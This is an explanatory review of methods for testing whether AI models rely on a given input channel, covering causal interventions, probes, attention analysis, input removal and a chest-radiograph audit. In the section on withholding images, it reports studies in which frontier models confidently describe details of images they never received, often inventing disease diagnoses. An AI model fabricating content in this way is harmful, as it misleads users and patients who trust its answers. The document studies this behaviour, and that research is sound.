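# Testing whether a model relies on an input channel: causal ablation and source-priority instructions

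## What it means for a model to rely on an input channel

Many AI models use several inputs to answer a question. A vision-language model takes an image and text, a speech model may get a recording and its transcript, and a chatbot with a search tool combines the documents it retrieves with what it learned in training. Each separable source of information is an input channel, and by extension so is the knowledge stored in the model's weights. To find out whether an answer depends on a channel, researchers change the channel, or the model's internal representation of it, and see whether the answer changes too. Accuracy alone doesn't show which channels a model relies on, because a model that copies the diagnosis from a referral note and ignores the X-ray beside it will score well as long as the notes are correct.

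Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) built 229 conflict items for *Which Source Wins?*, each with input channels that support different answers. In one item, about California's poverty rate in 2019, a chart supports the answer 11.8 and a written report next to it supports 14.8. To make the items, they started from real chart questions, altered the correct answer while keeping its unit and precision, and put the altered figure in the report. Where they could, they chose a number that appears nowhere in the chart, so that a reply of 14.8 suggests the model used the report rather than misread a bar.

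Suppose a model replies 14.8, although the two commercial models in the study mostly gave the chart's figure when the chart was legible. Whether the model used the chart depends on what "use" means, and the word has at least three meanings.

### Availability, default reliance, instructed reliance

The model may never have extracted the number 11.8, because the labels were too small or the image encoder lost them. Or it may have extracted the number and answered 14.8 anyway. Availability means that the model has extracted the channel's information, whether or not it uses that information in its answer.

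In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) give evidence that information from an input can be available inside a model without determining its answer. They showed ten vision-language models pictures such as a blue banana and asked for the colour, so that the image conflicted with stored knowledge that bananas are yellow. Simple linear classifiers (probes), trained on the models' early internal activity, recovered the pictured attribute with an average AUC above 0.86 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect), and did almost equally well whether the model went on to answer from the picture or from memory. The strength of this internal trace barely correlated with success (0.198), while the gap between the two answers' final scores correlated strongly (0.847). The first correlation is the informative one, because the model picks its answer from those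 final scores, which makes the second almost inevitable. However, the probe results do not show that the models used the trace for anything, and attention maps have the same limitation.

Default reliance is how much a model's answer changes when someone changes the channel's content without instructing the model which source to prefer. Ghosh and colleagues tried to measure this by telling models that neither source was privileged. Even with a neutral prompt, however, default reliance depends on both the model and the prompt's wording. On arithmetic problems, they compared the neutral prompt with an earlier one that presented the text as the problem and the image as an attachment, and the size of their main effect differed between the two prompts in four of five models.

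Instructed reliance is how far the answer follows the channel when the prompt tells the model to follow it. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) gave models conflicting inputs, such as a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat", and asked them to report either the image or the caption. Which source models favoured varied, and they often reported it regardless of the request, so compliance needs to be measured. In the poverty example, a model that answers 14.8 by default might answer 11.8 when told to trust the chart, or might still answer 14.8.

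### Reliance as the effect of an intervention

Charts and reports usually agree, so the answers of a model that reads only the report will correlate strongly with the chart, even though the model ignores it. To test whether a model relies on the chart, an experimenter has to set the chart's content independently of the report.

Causal inference has a notation for this. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, defines the operator do(x) as deleting whatever normally determines a variable, putting the constant x in its place, and leaving the rest of the system unchanged. With it, reliance on a channel C is

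R = E[Y | do(C = c, Z = z)] − E[Y | do(C = c′, Z = z)]

Here c is the channel's original content and c′ is its replacement. Z is everything else in the prompt, which stays at z in both terms. Y is a number that describes the answer, for example 1 if the answer is 11.8 and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over items and any randomness in the output. Reliance is the average Y with the real chart minus the average Y with a different chart, keeping the report and question the same. If the answer is 11.8 in 40 of 100 runs with the original chart and in 10 of 100 with the altered one (invented figures), reliance is 0.3. Pearl calls this the controlled direct effect.

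The formula leaves several choices open, and each can change the result. One is the value z at which the other variables are held. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, points out that this value does not change the effect in linear systems but generally does in nonlinear ones. He gives the example of a drug that works only in the presence of aspirin, so it has no effect when aspirin is held at zero but has one at some positive dose. In his example, the patient takes aspirin in response to the drug, but *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) makes clear that the effect of X can depend on z even when X has no influence on Z, provided the two interact in their effect on the outcome. Similarly, the chart does not influence the report, but a model might use the chart only when the report is vague, in which case its reliance on the chart has no single value.

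The choice of replacement c′ matters as much. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) removes a piece of information from the prompt. *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning* (2026) suppresses one channel at a time, for example by masking image regions or deleting the tokens of text read from a picture. Different choices of c′ can lead to opposite conclusions, as a chess experiment shows. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained a model to reason in "latent thoughts", internal vectors that replace written reasoning steps. Swapping these vectors for one fixed vector, or for random noise of matched size, left the share of legal moves statistically unchanged. Setting them to zero cut that share from about 61% to 9%, but removing them from the sequence altogether lowered it only slightly. Zeroing alone would have suggested that the model relies heavily on its thoughts, although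 their content hardly mattered and the model did fairly well without them. This is one model in one domain, but a drastic replacement may itself disrupt a model, whichever channel is tested.

Holding everything else fixed is also harder than the notation suggests. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that an edit to a text, even changing one word to alter a patient's gender, also shifts the vocabulary, syntax and token statistics, so part of the measured change may come from the wording. One remedy is to subtract the effect of a comparable harmless edit. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) defines reliance on a visual cue as the error rate after an edit that makes the cue misleading, minus the error rate after a matched edit that does not mislead.

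### Necessity and sufficiency

"The answer depends on the chart" can mean that the model would not have given this answer without the chart, or that the chart would have been enough to produce it. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines both as probabilities. Let x stand for "the chart shows 11.8" and y for "the model answers 11.8". A prime negates a statement, and a subscript marks what the experimenter sets.

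- The probability of necessity, PN = P(y′ₓ′ | x, y): given that the chart showed 11.8 and the model said so, the chance that it would not have said so with a different chart.
- The probability of sufficiency, PS = P(yₓ | x′, y′): given that the chart showed something else and the model answered something else, the chance that showing 11.8 would have produced the answer 11.8.

The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the chance that the model would give the answer with the chart but not without it.

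Suppose we run a model on 100 items twice, once with the original chart and once with a redrawn one. On 50 items, the model gives the original figure only with the original chart. On 30 it gives that figure both times, perhaps from memory, and on 20 it never does. With the original chart, the model gives the figure on 80 items, and the chart was necessary for 50 of them, so PN is 50/80, or about 0.63. With the redrawn chart, it gives a different answer on 70 items, and the original chart would have produced the original figure on 50 of them, so PS is 50/70, or about 0.71. PNS is 50/100, or 0.5, because the chart was both necessary and sufficient on 50 of the 100 items.

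Nobody can make this count in medicine, because the same patient cannot both take and not take the drug, so Tian and Pearl devote much of their paper to deriving bounds. With a model, an experimenter can run the same item both ways and record both outcomes, as long as the model's output is deterministic.

Removing a channel tests whether the model needs it to reach its answer. *Did the Model Use That?* removes a piece of information, samples four new answers, and counts how many still match the answer being tested. The paper notes that this measure assigns no influence to information that only reinforces what the model would have answered anyway. When either of two channels is enough to produce the answer, a removal test can fail to detect reliance on either one, a problem called overdetermination.

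### What happens between the prompt and the answer

Most of these models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. An image encoder similarly turns patches of a picture into vectors, so in a typical vision-language model the chart occupies a run of token positions next to those of the report and the question.

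The input then passes through a stack of layers. Each position has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds its result to. Layers contain attention heads, which move information between positions, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately. An attention head at one position computes a query, compares it with a key at every position it can read, and takes in a weighted mixture of the corresponding values. The chart's content can therefore reach the end of the prompt, where the answer begins, only through attention.

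As it generates text, the model stores the keys and values of earlier positions in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. A new token can get information about the chart only through these entries. Some belong to the image's own positions, and others belong to later positions that have already incorporated some information from the image.

At the last layer the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers usually work with the logarithm: a probability of 0.5 has a log-probability of −0.69, and one of 0.05 has −3.0. To score a whole answer, they feed it to the model token by token and add up the log-probabilities. The margin compares two answers in this way. In the form that Ghosh and colleagues use,

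m = (1/|a_T|) · log p(a_T | prompt) − (1/|a_I|) · log p(a_I | prompt)

where a_T is the answer that the text supports, a_I the answer that the image supports, and |a| the number of tokens in each. Dividing by length keeps longer answers from losing merely because they multiply more probabilities together. A positive margin favours the text, here 14.8, and a negative one the image.

If a model strongly favours 14.8, an altered chart may shift the margin considerably without changing the answer. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026), which sets retrieved passages against stored knowledge, keeps both measures because the discrete answer shows which source the model followed, while the continuous score shows movement before the answer flips. The two measures are not interchangeable. Across 26,893 usable observations on arithmetic conflicts, the sign of Ghosh and colleagues' margin matched the source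 of the written answer 75.4% of the time. Part of the disagreement may come from the set-up, since the margin scores an immediate answer while the written one followed step-by-step working.

### What an experimenter can touch

With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, an experimenter can edit the prompt, read the log-probability of any answer, record the residual stream, switch off an attention head, block attention to the chart's positions, or overwrite entries in the cache. Access to the internals lets the experimenter answer different questions. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) explains in its glossary of interventions that changing an input token tests the model's sensitivity to that token but does not show where or how the model uses it. Replacing the residual stream at one position shows where the model carries the important state, but not which feature of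 that state matters.

With a closed model, experimenters can only send prompts and read outputs. Ghosh and colleagues could not compute margins for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna or Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash, because the interfaces they used return no scores for an answer that the experimenter supplies, so they counted written answers instead. Results also varied between runs. In two nominally identical runs on undamaged arithmetic conflicts, GPT-5.6-Luna favoured the text in 65.9% and 60.2% of cases. A five-point difference between two conditions on a closed model may therefore be only variation between runs. Experimenters can still test such models by changing the inputs and the instructions many times.

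### A toy model

The later methods are easier to follow on a model small enough to work out by hand. Let

margin = w_P × image evidence + w_T × text evidence

where evidence is +1 if the channel supports 14.8 and −1 if it supports 11.8. A positive margin produces the answer 14.8. Set w_P = 1 and w_T = 2. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | Chart shows | Report gives | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
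| Conflict | 11.8 (−1) | 14.8 (+1) | −1 + 2 = +1 | 14.8 |
| Agreement | 14.8 (+1) | 14.8 (+1) | 1 + 2 = +3 | 14.8 |

In the conflict case, the model gives the report's answer. If each answer is a single token, the margin of 1 makes 14.8 about 2.7 times as probable as 11.8. Redrawing the chart to show 14.8 as well, which turns the first row into the second, raises the margin by 2 but doesn't change the answer. Reliance on the chart is therefore zero when measured by the answer and 2, or twice w_P, when measured by the margin. Changing the report from 14.8 to 11.8 instead moves the conflict case's margin from +1 to −3 and changes the answer to 11.8.

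In the agreement case, changing the chart to 11.8 lowers the margin from 3 to 1, again a shift of 2. The shift is the same in both cases because the toy model is linear, so Pearl's warning about the value of z does not apply here. If a blank channel counts as 0, blanking the chart leaves a margin of 2 and blanking the report leaves a margin of 1. The answer is 14.8 either way.

Some real models behave roughly like this. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) fitted nearly the same equation to four small open-weight models on 2,765 conflict items. They measured each channel's evidence as the model's preference when shown that channel alone, minus its preference when shown only the question. To predict the margin with both channels present, they added the weighted evidence from each channel to the question-only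 preference. They fitted the weights on items with at most one blurred or garbled channel and tested them on new items with both channels damaged. The equation accounted for 80 to 86% of the variance in three models and 69% in the fourth, Gemma3-4B. Adding a term for interaction between the channels improved the fit by at most a tenth of a percentage point. A rule that follows only the more confident channel did much worse.

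Because toy evidence is always +1 or −1, w_T has to represent both how strongly the report supports 14.8 and how much weight the model gives to text. Barua and colleagues' equation also separates these two quantities. On one set of real-world photographs, Qwen3.5-4B gave text only about two thirds of the weight it gave to images, but the text evidence was 2.9 times as strong, since a passage states its answer and a picture needs interpreting. Multiplying weight by strength, text contributed almost twice as much as the image, so the model tended to favour the text even though it gave images more weight.

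## Attention, decoding and overlap as evidence of use

Barua and colleagues could estimate separate weights for image and text because their items set the two against each other. Ordinary data rarely does, and when the channels agree, even a complete record of a model's inputs and margins does not reveal which one the model used. In the toy model, if both channels carry the same evidence e, the margin is

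margin = w_P × e + w_T × e = (w_P + w_T) × e

Such data fix the sum of the weights at 3, and every pair of weights with that sum fits equally well.

| w_P | w_T | Both support 14.8 | Both support 11.8 | Chart 11.8, report 14.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +3 | −3 | +1, answer 14.8 |
| 0 | 3 | +3 | −3 | +3, answer 14.8 |
| 3 | 0 | +3 | −3 | −3, answer 11.8 |

The model in the second row ignores the chart and the one in the third ignores the report, but their results differ only in the last column. Collecting more items on which the chart and the report agree doesn't help distinguish them.

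Real models present the same difficulty. *The Attribution Blind Spot* tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on 120 questions that the model could answer from memory. When a passage supported the remembered answer, the model gave that answer 119 times, but these answers did not show whether it had relied on the passage or on memory. When the passage named a different answer, the model followed the passage on 75 questions, gave the remembered answer on 37 and gave neither on 8.

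Conflict items take work to build, so researchers often look for signs of use in a single ordinary run instead. They check how much attention the channel gets, whether its content can be decoded from the model's internal vectors, whether its wording appears in the output, or whether some internal change predicts the answer.

### Attention weights

An attention head's output is the mixture Σ αᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the value at position i and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. To score a channel, researchers add up the weights on its positions, often averaging over heads and layers. A weight measures how much of a position's value enters the mixture, regardless of what that value contains or what later layers do with it. A head can put 0.9 of its weight on a chart without affecting the answer if the values there are close to zero or point in a direction that later layers don't use. The model may also use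 a chart that gets low weight, since the positions after it may already carry its content.

Researchers were debating whether attention shows which inputs a model uses before transformers dominated the field. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks, which read text word by word, with a single attention layer to pool the results. They ranked words by attention and by how much deleting each one changed the prediction. On film reviews the two rankings correlated at only about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also easily found different attention weights that produced the same prediction. On one negative review the network attended mostly to "waste", but moving the attention to "was" left the prediction the same.

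Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but not their second experiment, which overwrote the attention weights one text at a time without changing the parameters that compute them. It therefore hadn't shown that any trained model would attend in that way. Film reviews average 179 words, and many different mixtures of 179 values will give the same positive-or-negative score, so finding a second set of weights that works doesn't make the first set wrong.

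Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the trained network's attention weights to a much simpler classifier that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this classifier reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.905, compared with 0.863 when all words counted equally and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to attend differently. Learned attention therefore picks out words that are useful for the task, but this doesn't show that the original network's answer depended on those words.

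Finding that out requires changing the attention in the model itself. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, has four heads that tend to attend from a verb to its subject. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) forced these heads to attend from the verb only to the wrong noun, such as "window" in "The woman by the window is". If these heads determined which noun the model treats as the subject, the model should then rate "dusty" as a more likely next word than "amused". The average score over such sentences fell from 0.94 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 means the model continues as if the woman were the only noun and 0 means it continues as if the window were, so the model still favoured the true subject.

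Timkey and Linzen repeated the intervention on random sets of four other heads. On the scale just described, the random heads had the larger effect in 12% of resamples, too often to conclude that the syntax heads have a special role. On a second measure, which covers the whole next-word distribution, the figure was 3.5%, just under the usual 5% threshold. The evidence comes from 48 English sentences and one small, old model, so the syntax heads may still have a modest special role, but the results do rule out the simple reading that the model treats whichever word these heads attend to as the subject. The same information probably also reaches the next-word prediction by other routes.

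Geneformer is a transformer trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells, with genes as its tokens. Some biologists treat its attention weights as a map of which genes regulate which. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well their attention recovered the regulatory links in a reference database. He then switched off heads and measured how well the model identified the genes whose activity changes when experimenters suppress another gene. With all heads on, the AUC was 0.704. Switching off the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 heads did not change it significantly (0.701 to 0.704), while switching off 20 random heads caused a small but significant drop to 0.697.

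This comparison may favour the random heads. The baseline equals the score that Kendiukhov reports for attention weights at layer 13, which suggests that he computed the outcome from those weights. If so, switching off heads in later layers could not change the outcome, and switching off all of layer 14 did leave the score exactly at baseline. The regulatory signal was strongest in late layers, so the top-ranked heads may be in layers where switching them off can have little effect on the score. Comparing them with random heads from the same layers would settle this.

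His other result does not depend on the ablation. The variance of each gene's activity, computed without a model or pairs of genes, predicted the affected genes with an AUC of 0.881. Adding attention weights to a predictor built on such single-gene statistics changed its AUC by −0.0004; the attention map had looked informative because it correlated with these simpler statistics.

### Decoding a channel's content

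If a probe can accurately read a channel's content from the model's internal vectors, that content is available to later layers, but they may not use it. For example, the models studied by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues encoded a banana's blue color but answered from memory.

One way to test whether the information matters is to delete it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from BERT's final vectors. They then projected the vectors to remove the directions the classifier used, trained another classifier on what was left, and repeated the process until the classifiers did no better than always guessing the most common label. They passed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they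 removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. The probe could tell where phrases start far better than the 59% accuracy of guessing, but deleting that information did no harm. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, although six is a small sample. The last row of the table shows why the control matters, because deleting dependency information meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in each vector, and removing that many at random was nearly as destructive.

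The phrase-boundary result applies only to the end of the network. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used this information in earlier layers and no longer needed it there. When they hid the words BERT had to predict, deleting phrase boundaries did lower accuracy by about one percentage point. The deletion method was also imprecise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) tested it in three cases, and in two of them random removal did more damage than targeted removal. This never happened with mean projection or LEACE, so the older figures are best treated as rough.

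Information can also be decodable and influence the answer without ever deciding it. In the toy model, the chart moves the margin by w_P in every conflict, but the report outweighs it. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, found something like this in robot controllers built on video generators, which often reach for the object familiar from training, whatever the instruction says. They compared the controller's internal vectors for the same scene under two instructions, isolated the part that changed with the instruction, and amplified it at the object the instruction named. One controller's success rate on picking tasks rose from 3.8% to 53.0% without retraining, so later layers could evidently act on the signal. Amplification doesn't measure how much the signal contributed at its normal strength.

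Researchers can't probe the internal vectors of a closed model, and the nearest substitute is to ask it directly. For *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) wrote scenarios in which two sources contradicted each other. One source had been right in 7 of its last 8 reports and the other in 4 of 8. In separate prompts, they asked each model which source had the better record and which claim it accepted. They then swapped the records and left the rest of the scenario unchanged.

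Three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters identified the better source more than 99% of the time, but the swap moved their choices by only 0 to 4 percentage points. Restricting the analysis to scenarios where Qwen3.5-27B had identified the better source both times made no difference. Changing the order of the reports in the prompt moved that model's choices much more, by 44 points.

Other models recognised the better source just as reliably and did use the record. The swap moved Claude Opus 4.7 by 33 points, Kimi-K2.6 by 88 and GPT-6 Sol by the full 100, while GPT-5.4 moved by only 6. Models with nearly identical recognition scores therefore differed widely in how much they relied on the record. Reliance also changed within a single model when Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts just before the decision. The swap effect in Qwen3.5-27B rose from 1 point to about 26 across all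 their scenarios.

### Text shared by channel and output

A common way to measure overlap between a document and an answer is to count shared n-grams, sequences of n consecutive tokens. Shared phrases are not enough to show that the model took them from the document. The two texts may share wording because both deal with the same question, and a model that never saw the document might have written the same thing.

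Lorup (2026), in *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels*, ran into this problem with a 7-billion-parameter model that plays two roles. A proposer reasons in private and then makes a public statement, and a verifier reads the statement and responds. In one version, an attention mask prevents the verifier from reading the proposer's private notes. Counting shared 4-grams still indicated 84% leakage with the mask. Most of the overlap came from both roles writing down the same equations and facts as they worked on the same problem. After subtracting phrases already present in the prompt or the public statements, Lorup got 54% with the mask and 64% without it, a difference of only 10 percentage points even though the unmasked verifier could read the private notes.

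Planted text, or canaries, failed in the opposite direction. Lorup put random strings or absurd claims into the private notes and checked whether the verifier repeated them. It never did, with or without the mask. A model that can read nonsense has little reason to repeat it, so the lack of repetition didn't show whether the verifier had access to the notes.

The replacement test changes the notes themselves. Let X be the proposer's private notes, P the public statement and T the text the verifier went on to write. The experimenter swaps X for X′, a donor block of notes from another problem, and leaves the tokens of P and T as they were. The model then scores T after each version. Its average surprise per token is

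ℓ(C, T) = −(1/|T|) Σ log p(tᵢ | C, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where C is everything that precedes T, and the influence of the notes is

Δ = ℓ(with X′, T) − ℓ(with X, T)

A positive Δ means the original notes made the verifier's text more likely than the donor notes did. If the average surprise is 0.40 with the original notes and 0.47 with the donor notes (invented figures), Δ is 0.07, and the original notes made each token about 7% more probable on average.

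Lorup reported influence in 54.4% of cases without the mask and 13.6% with it. He defines this rate as the share of positive Δs, but a donor block that only added noise would make about half of them positive. The average Δ is easier to interpret, and it fell from 0.068 to 0.022 with the mask.

The donor has to be exactly as long as the original, because otherwise every later token changes position, which can alter its probability even if the verifier cannot read the notes. With lengths matched, the masked model still showed influence from proposer to verifier in 25.3% of cases, compared with 2.0% in the other direction. Lorup found the same asymmetry in a larger run of 13,734 comparisons on three versions of the model.

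So the proposer's notes affected the verifier through the public statement, despite the mask. The statement's words were the same in both runs, but the model had computed its internal vectors at those words while attending to the private notes, and the mask let the verifier attend to those vectors. When Lorup also blocked the links from the private notes to the public statement, Δ became exactly zero in every comparison. Δ must be zero if the notes have no other path to the verifier, so the zeros confirm that the block closed every route. They also show that fixing the text of the other channels, the Z in the definition of reliance, does not fix the vectors at their positions.

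The results are limited to one family of models. Δ also measures only whether the notes made existing text more likely, so the verifier might have reached the same verdict with the donor notes.

### Internal changes that predict the choice

A measurement inside the model can predict which source it will follow and still be useless for changing that choice. *The Attribution Blind Spot* ran each question twice, once with a passage that agreed with the model's memory and once with one that contradicted it, and subtracted the internal vectors of one run from those of the other. It then compared two summaries of this difference, its size and its signed position along the first principal component, which is the direction in which such differences vary most across training items.

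On 112 conflicts between passage and memory in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, magnitude predicted the source of the answer with an AUC of 0.960, compared with 0.593 for the signed score. Interventions reversed the ranking. On 110 conflicts where the model had answered from memory, pushing its vectors along the principal component switched 24 answers to the passage's. An equally large push based on magnitude alone switched none, and it shifted the margin by 0.005, compared with 0.412 for the principal-component push. When passage and memory agreed, the model's accuracy fell to about 70% with the magnitude push, compared with 98% with the principal-component push.

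The size of a change in the model's vectors has no direction, so no push on those vectors corresponds to it exactly. The failure of the pushes to switch any answers therefore doesn't prove that the measured changes were irrelevant. A passage that strongly affects the model will probably both change its vectors a lot and determine the answer in a conflict. The size of the change would then predict the answer without causing it.

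### Choosing what to intervene on

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form more than 17 million possible sets of four, too many to test them all. Observational measures help to decide where to start. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recommend using attention maps to form hypotheses that ablation can then test. A probe can also narrow the search. If it does no better than chance at some layer, deleting what it found there would be pointless, though a more complex classifier might still recover the information.

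Ji and colleagues found that probes identified the instructed object much more accurately in controllers that follow instructions than in those that don't. This was only a correlation, but it led them to train a controller to make the instructed object easier to decode. Success on a benchmark of unfamiliar instructions then rose from 5.1% to 65.1%.

A shortlist can also leave out components that matter, and Kendiukhov's random heads are a possible example. Testing some low-scoring and randomly chosen components as well takes little extra work, and without them there is no way to tell whether the observational score helped find the components that matter.

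## Removing, replacing and contradicting one input

An experimenter can test a channel by editing the prompt, without access to the model's internals. Each edit is a different choice of the replacement content c′ in the formula for reliance, so each tests a different counterfactual. In the earlier poverty question, the chart supports 11.8 and the report supports 14.8. An experimenter could do any of the following to the chart.

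| Edit to the chart | Counterfactual it tests | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold it | Would the model give this answer with no chart? | The prompt refers to something missing, so the model may refuse, guess or invent a chart |
| Replace it with a blank or noise | Would it give this answer if the chart had no content? | The model gets an image unlike those it usually sees with such questions |
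| Cover the relevant part | Does the answer depend on that part? | A black rectangle appears, and the rest of the chart may still give the answer away |
| Cover an irrelevant part | Does covering anything at all change the answer? | It hides other content |
| Swap in another item's chart | Does the answer depend on this particular chart? | The format stays intact, but everything in the chart changes at once |
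| Redraw it to support another answer | Which source does the model follow? | The prompt may now contain a contradiction that the model can notice |
| Blur it in steps | How far does the model's preference move as the chart becomes harder to read? | Poor quality may also make the source look unreliable |

### Withholding the image

Withholding a channel can leave the model with an odd prompt, such as a question about a missing image, so the intervention is less clean than it sounds. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about images in 20 categories and sent them to frontier models without the images. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions common in benchmark prompts raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

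The invented details were also biased towards disease. When Gemini-3-Pro was asked to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each, it named an illness more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis. A model whose image has been removed may therefore answer as though it had a different one, and the experiment would then compare the real image with an imaginary one instead of with no image.

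Asadi and colleagues then ran four frontier models on six visual benchmarks with and without the images. Without them, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average, with a range of 60% to 99% across benchmarks and medical benchmarks near the top. This ratio is not corrected for guessing. On four-option questions, a model that scores 50% with the image and 25% without it keeps half its accuracy, even though random guessing would also score 25%.

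Even with that correction, accuracy without images mainly measures how often the benchmark's text is enough to answer correctly. A model that could answer from the text may still use the image when it has one. In the toy model's agreement case, blanking the chart leaves the answer at 14.8, even though the chart supplies a third of the margin.

The result also depends on what the prompt says about the missing image. GPT-5.1 scored markedly lower when Asadi and colleagues told it there was no image and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without comment. They suggest that a request to guess makes the model more conservative. Any report of a model's accuracy without the image needs to include the prompt.

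Substituting another image avoids the problem of a missing attachment, but models can also have a default answer for substitute images. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) replaced chest radiographs with noise or an unrelated photograph and asked whether a finding such as pneumonia was present. The multimodal models that relied on real radiographs when given them answered No every time they were given a substitute. Their accuracy with the substitutes was therefore the proportion of questions whose correct answer was No, and a different mix of questions would have changed how important the images seemed.

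On some questions, models are rarely right without the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg et al., 2026) tested six open-weight models on 540 images from public benchmarks, using both the original questions and new ones written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the original questions, accuracy fell from 40–69% with the image to 5–9% without it. Accuracy without the image was similarly low on the new questions. These results need not conflict with *Mirage*, since the models were smaller and the benchmarks mostly different. Also, a model that declined to answer without the image would be marked wrong, even if it could have guessed correctly.

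### Models that never get the channel

Researchers can also train a separate model without the input, called a partial-input baseline, instead of removing the input from a finished model. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier multimodal model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must therefore have found many of the answers using patterns in the questions.

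The failure of a baseline that sees only part of the input supports a much weaker conclusion than its success. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* using SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. They made a version with a meaningless code word in each sentence. Code word A in the premise means "follows" if the hypothesis contains B, "contradicts" if it contains F, and "neither" if it contains D. Likewise, the meaning of B in the hypothesis depends on whether the premise contains A, C or E. A model that sees only one sentence therefore can't do better than chance, while a model that sees both can get every item right from the code words without understanding either sentence.

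Feng and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in the real dataset. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples that had seemed to require the premise. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". The classifier correctly chose "contradicts", apparently because children near cameras in the training data are usually smiling.

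The accuracy of Singla and colleagues' models collapsed without the image, so the text alone was not enough for them. They may still have used the image in the wrong way. For instance, a model could combine the question with a hospital's marking on the film, without using any information from the lungs.

### The chest-radiograph audit

An experimenter can find out which part of an image matters by covering one part at a time. In their main experiment, Lotfinia and colleagues tested nine systems on 2,575 yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs. Six were multimodal models, two were language models that got only the question, and one, RAD-DINO, was a classifier that got only the image. On some radiographs, radiologists had drawn a box around the evidence for the finding.

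Each system answered with the original radiograph and with three substitutes. The first was the original with a black rectangle over the radiologists' box, and the second had a rectangle of the same size over an irrelevant region. The third was a different patient's radiograph with the same label, so if the original showed pneumonia, the replacement did too. The table's last three columns give the percentage of originally correct answers that changed.

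| System | Accuracy (%) | Relevant region covered | Irrelevant region covered | Same-label swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 66.2 | 33.2 | 4.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 64.7 | 24.5 | 9.7 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 62.9 | 17.5 | 9.9 | 21.3 |
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 58.8 | 6.4 | 0.5 | 17.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 55.3 | 33.5 | 5.6 | 23.5 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 43.0 | 40.0 | 44.0 | 15.5 |
| MedGemma-27B-text (text only) | 60.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
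| LLaVA-Med-7B | 51.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (text only) | 45.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lotfinia and colleagues sort the systems into five that use the image selectively (the first five rows), one that is unstable (Mistral) and three that ignore the image. The irrelevant rectangle separates Mistral from the first group. Mistral would have looked like the most image-dependent system if judged only by the relevant region, but it changed its answer slightly more often when the rectangle covered something irrelevant. Only 25 cases were usable for this comparison, so the evidence about Mistral is limited.

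The count of three models out of nine that ignore the image overstates the problem, because two of the three never received one. The third, LLaVA-Med-7B, was built for medical images but answered Yes to practically everything.

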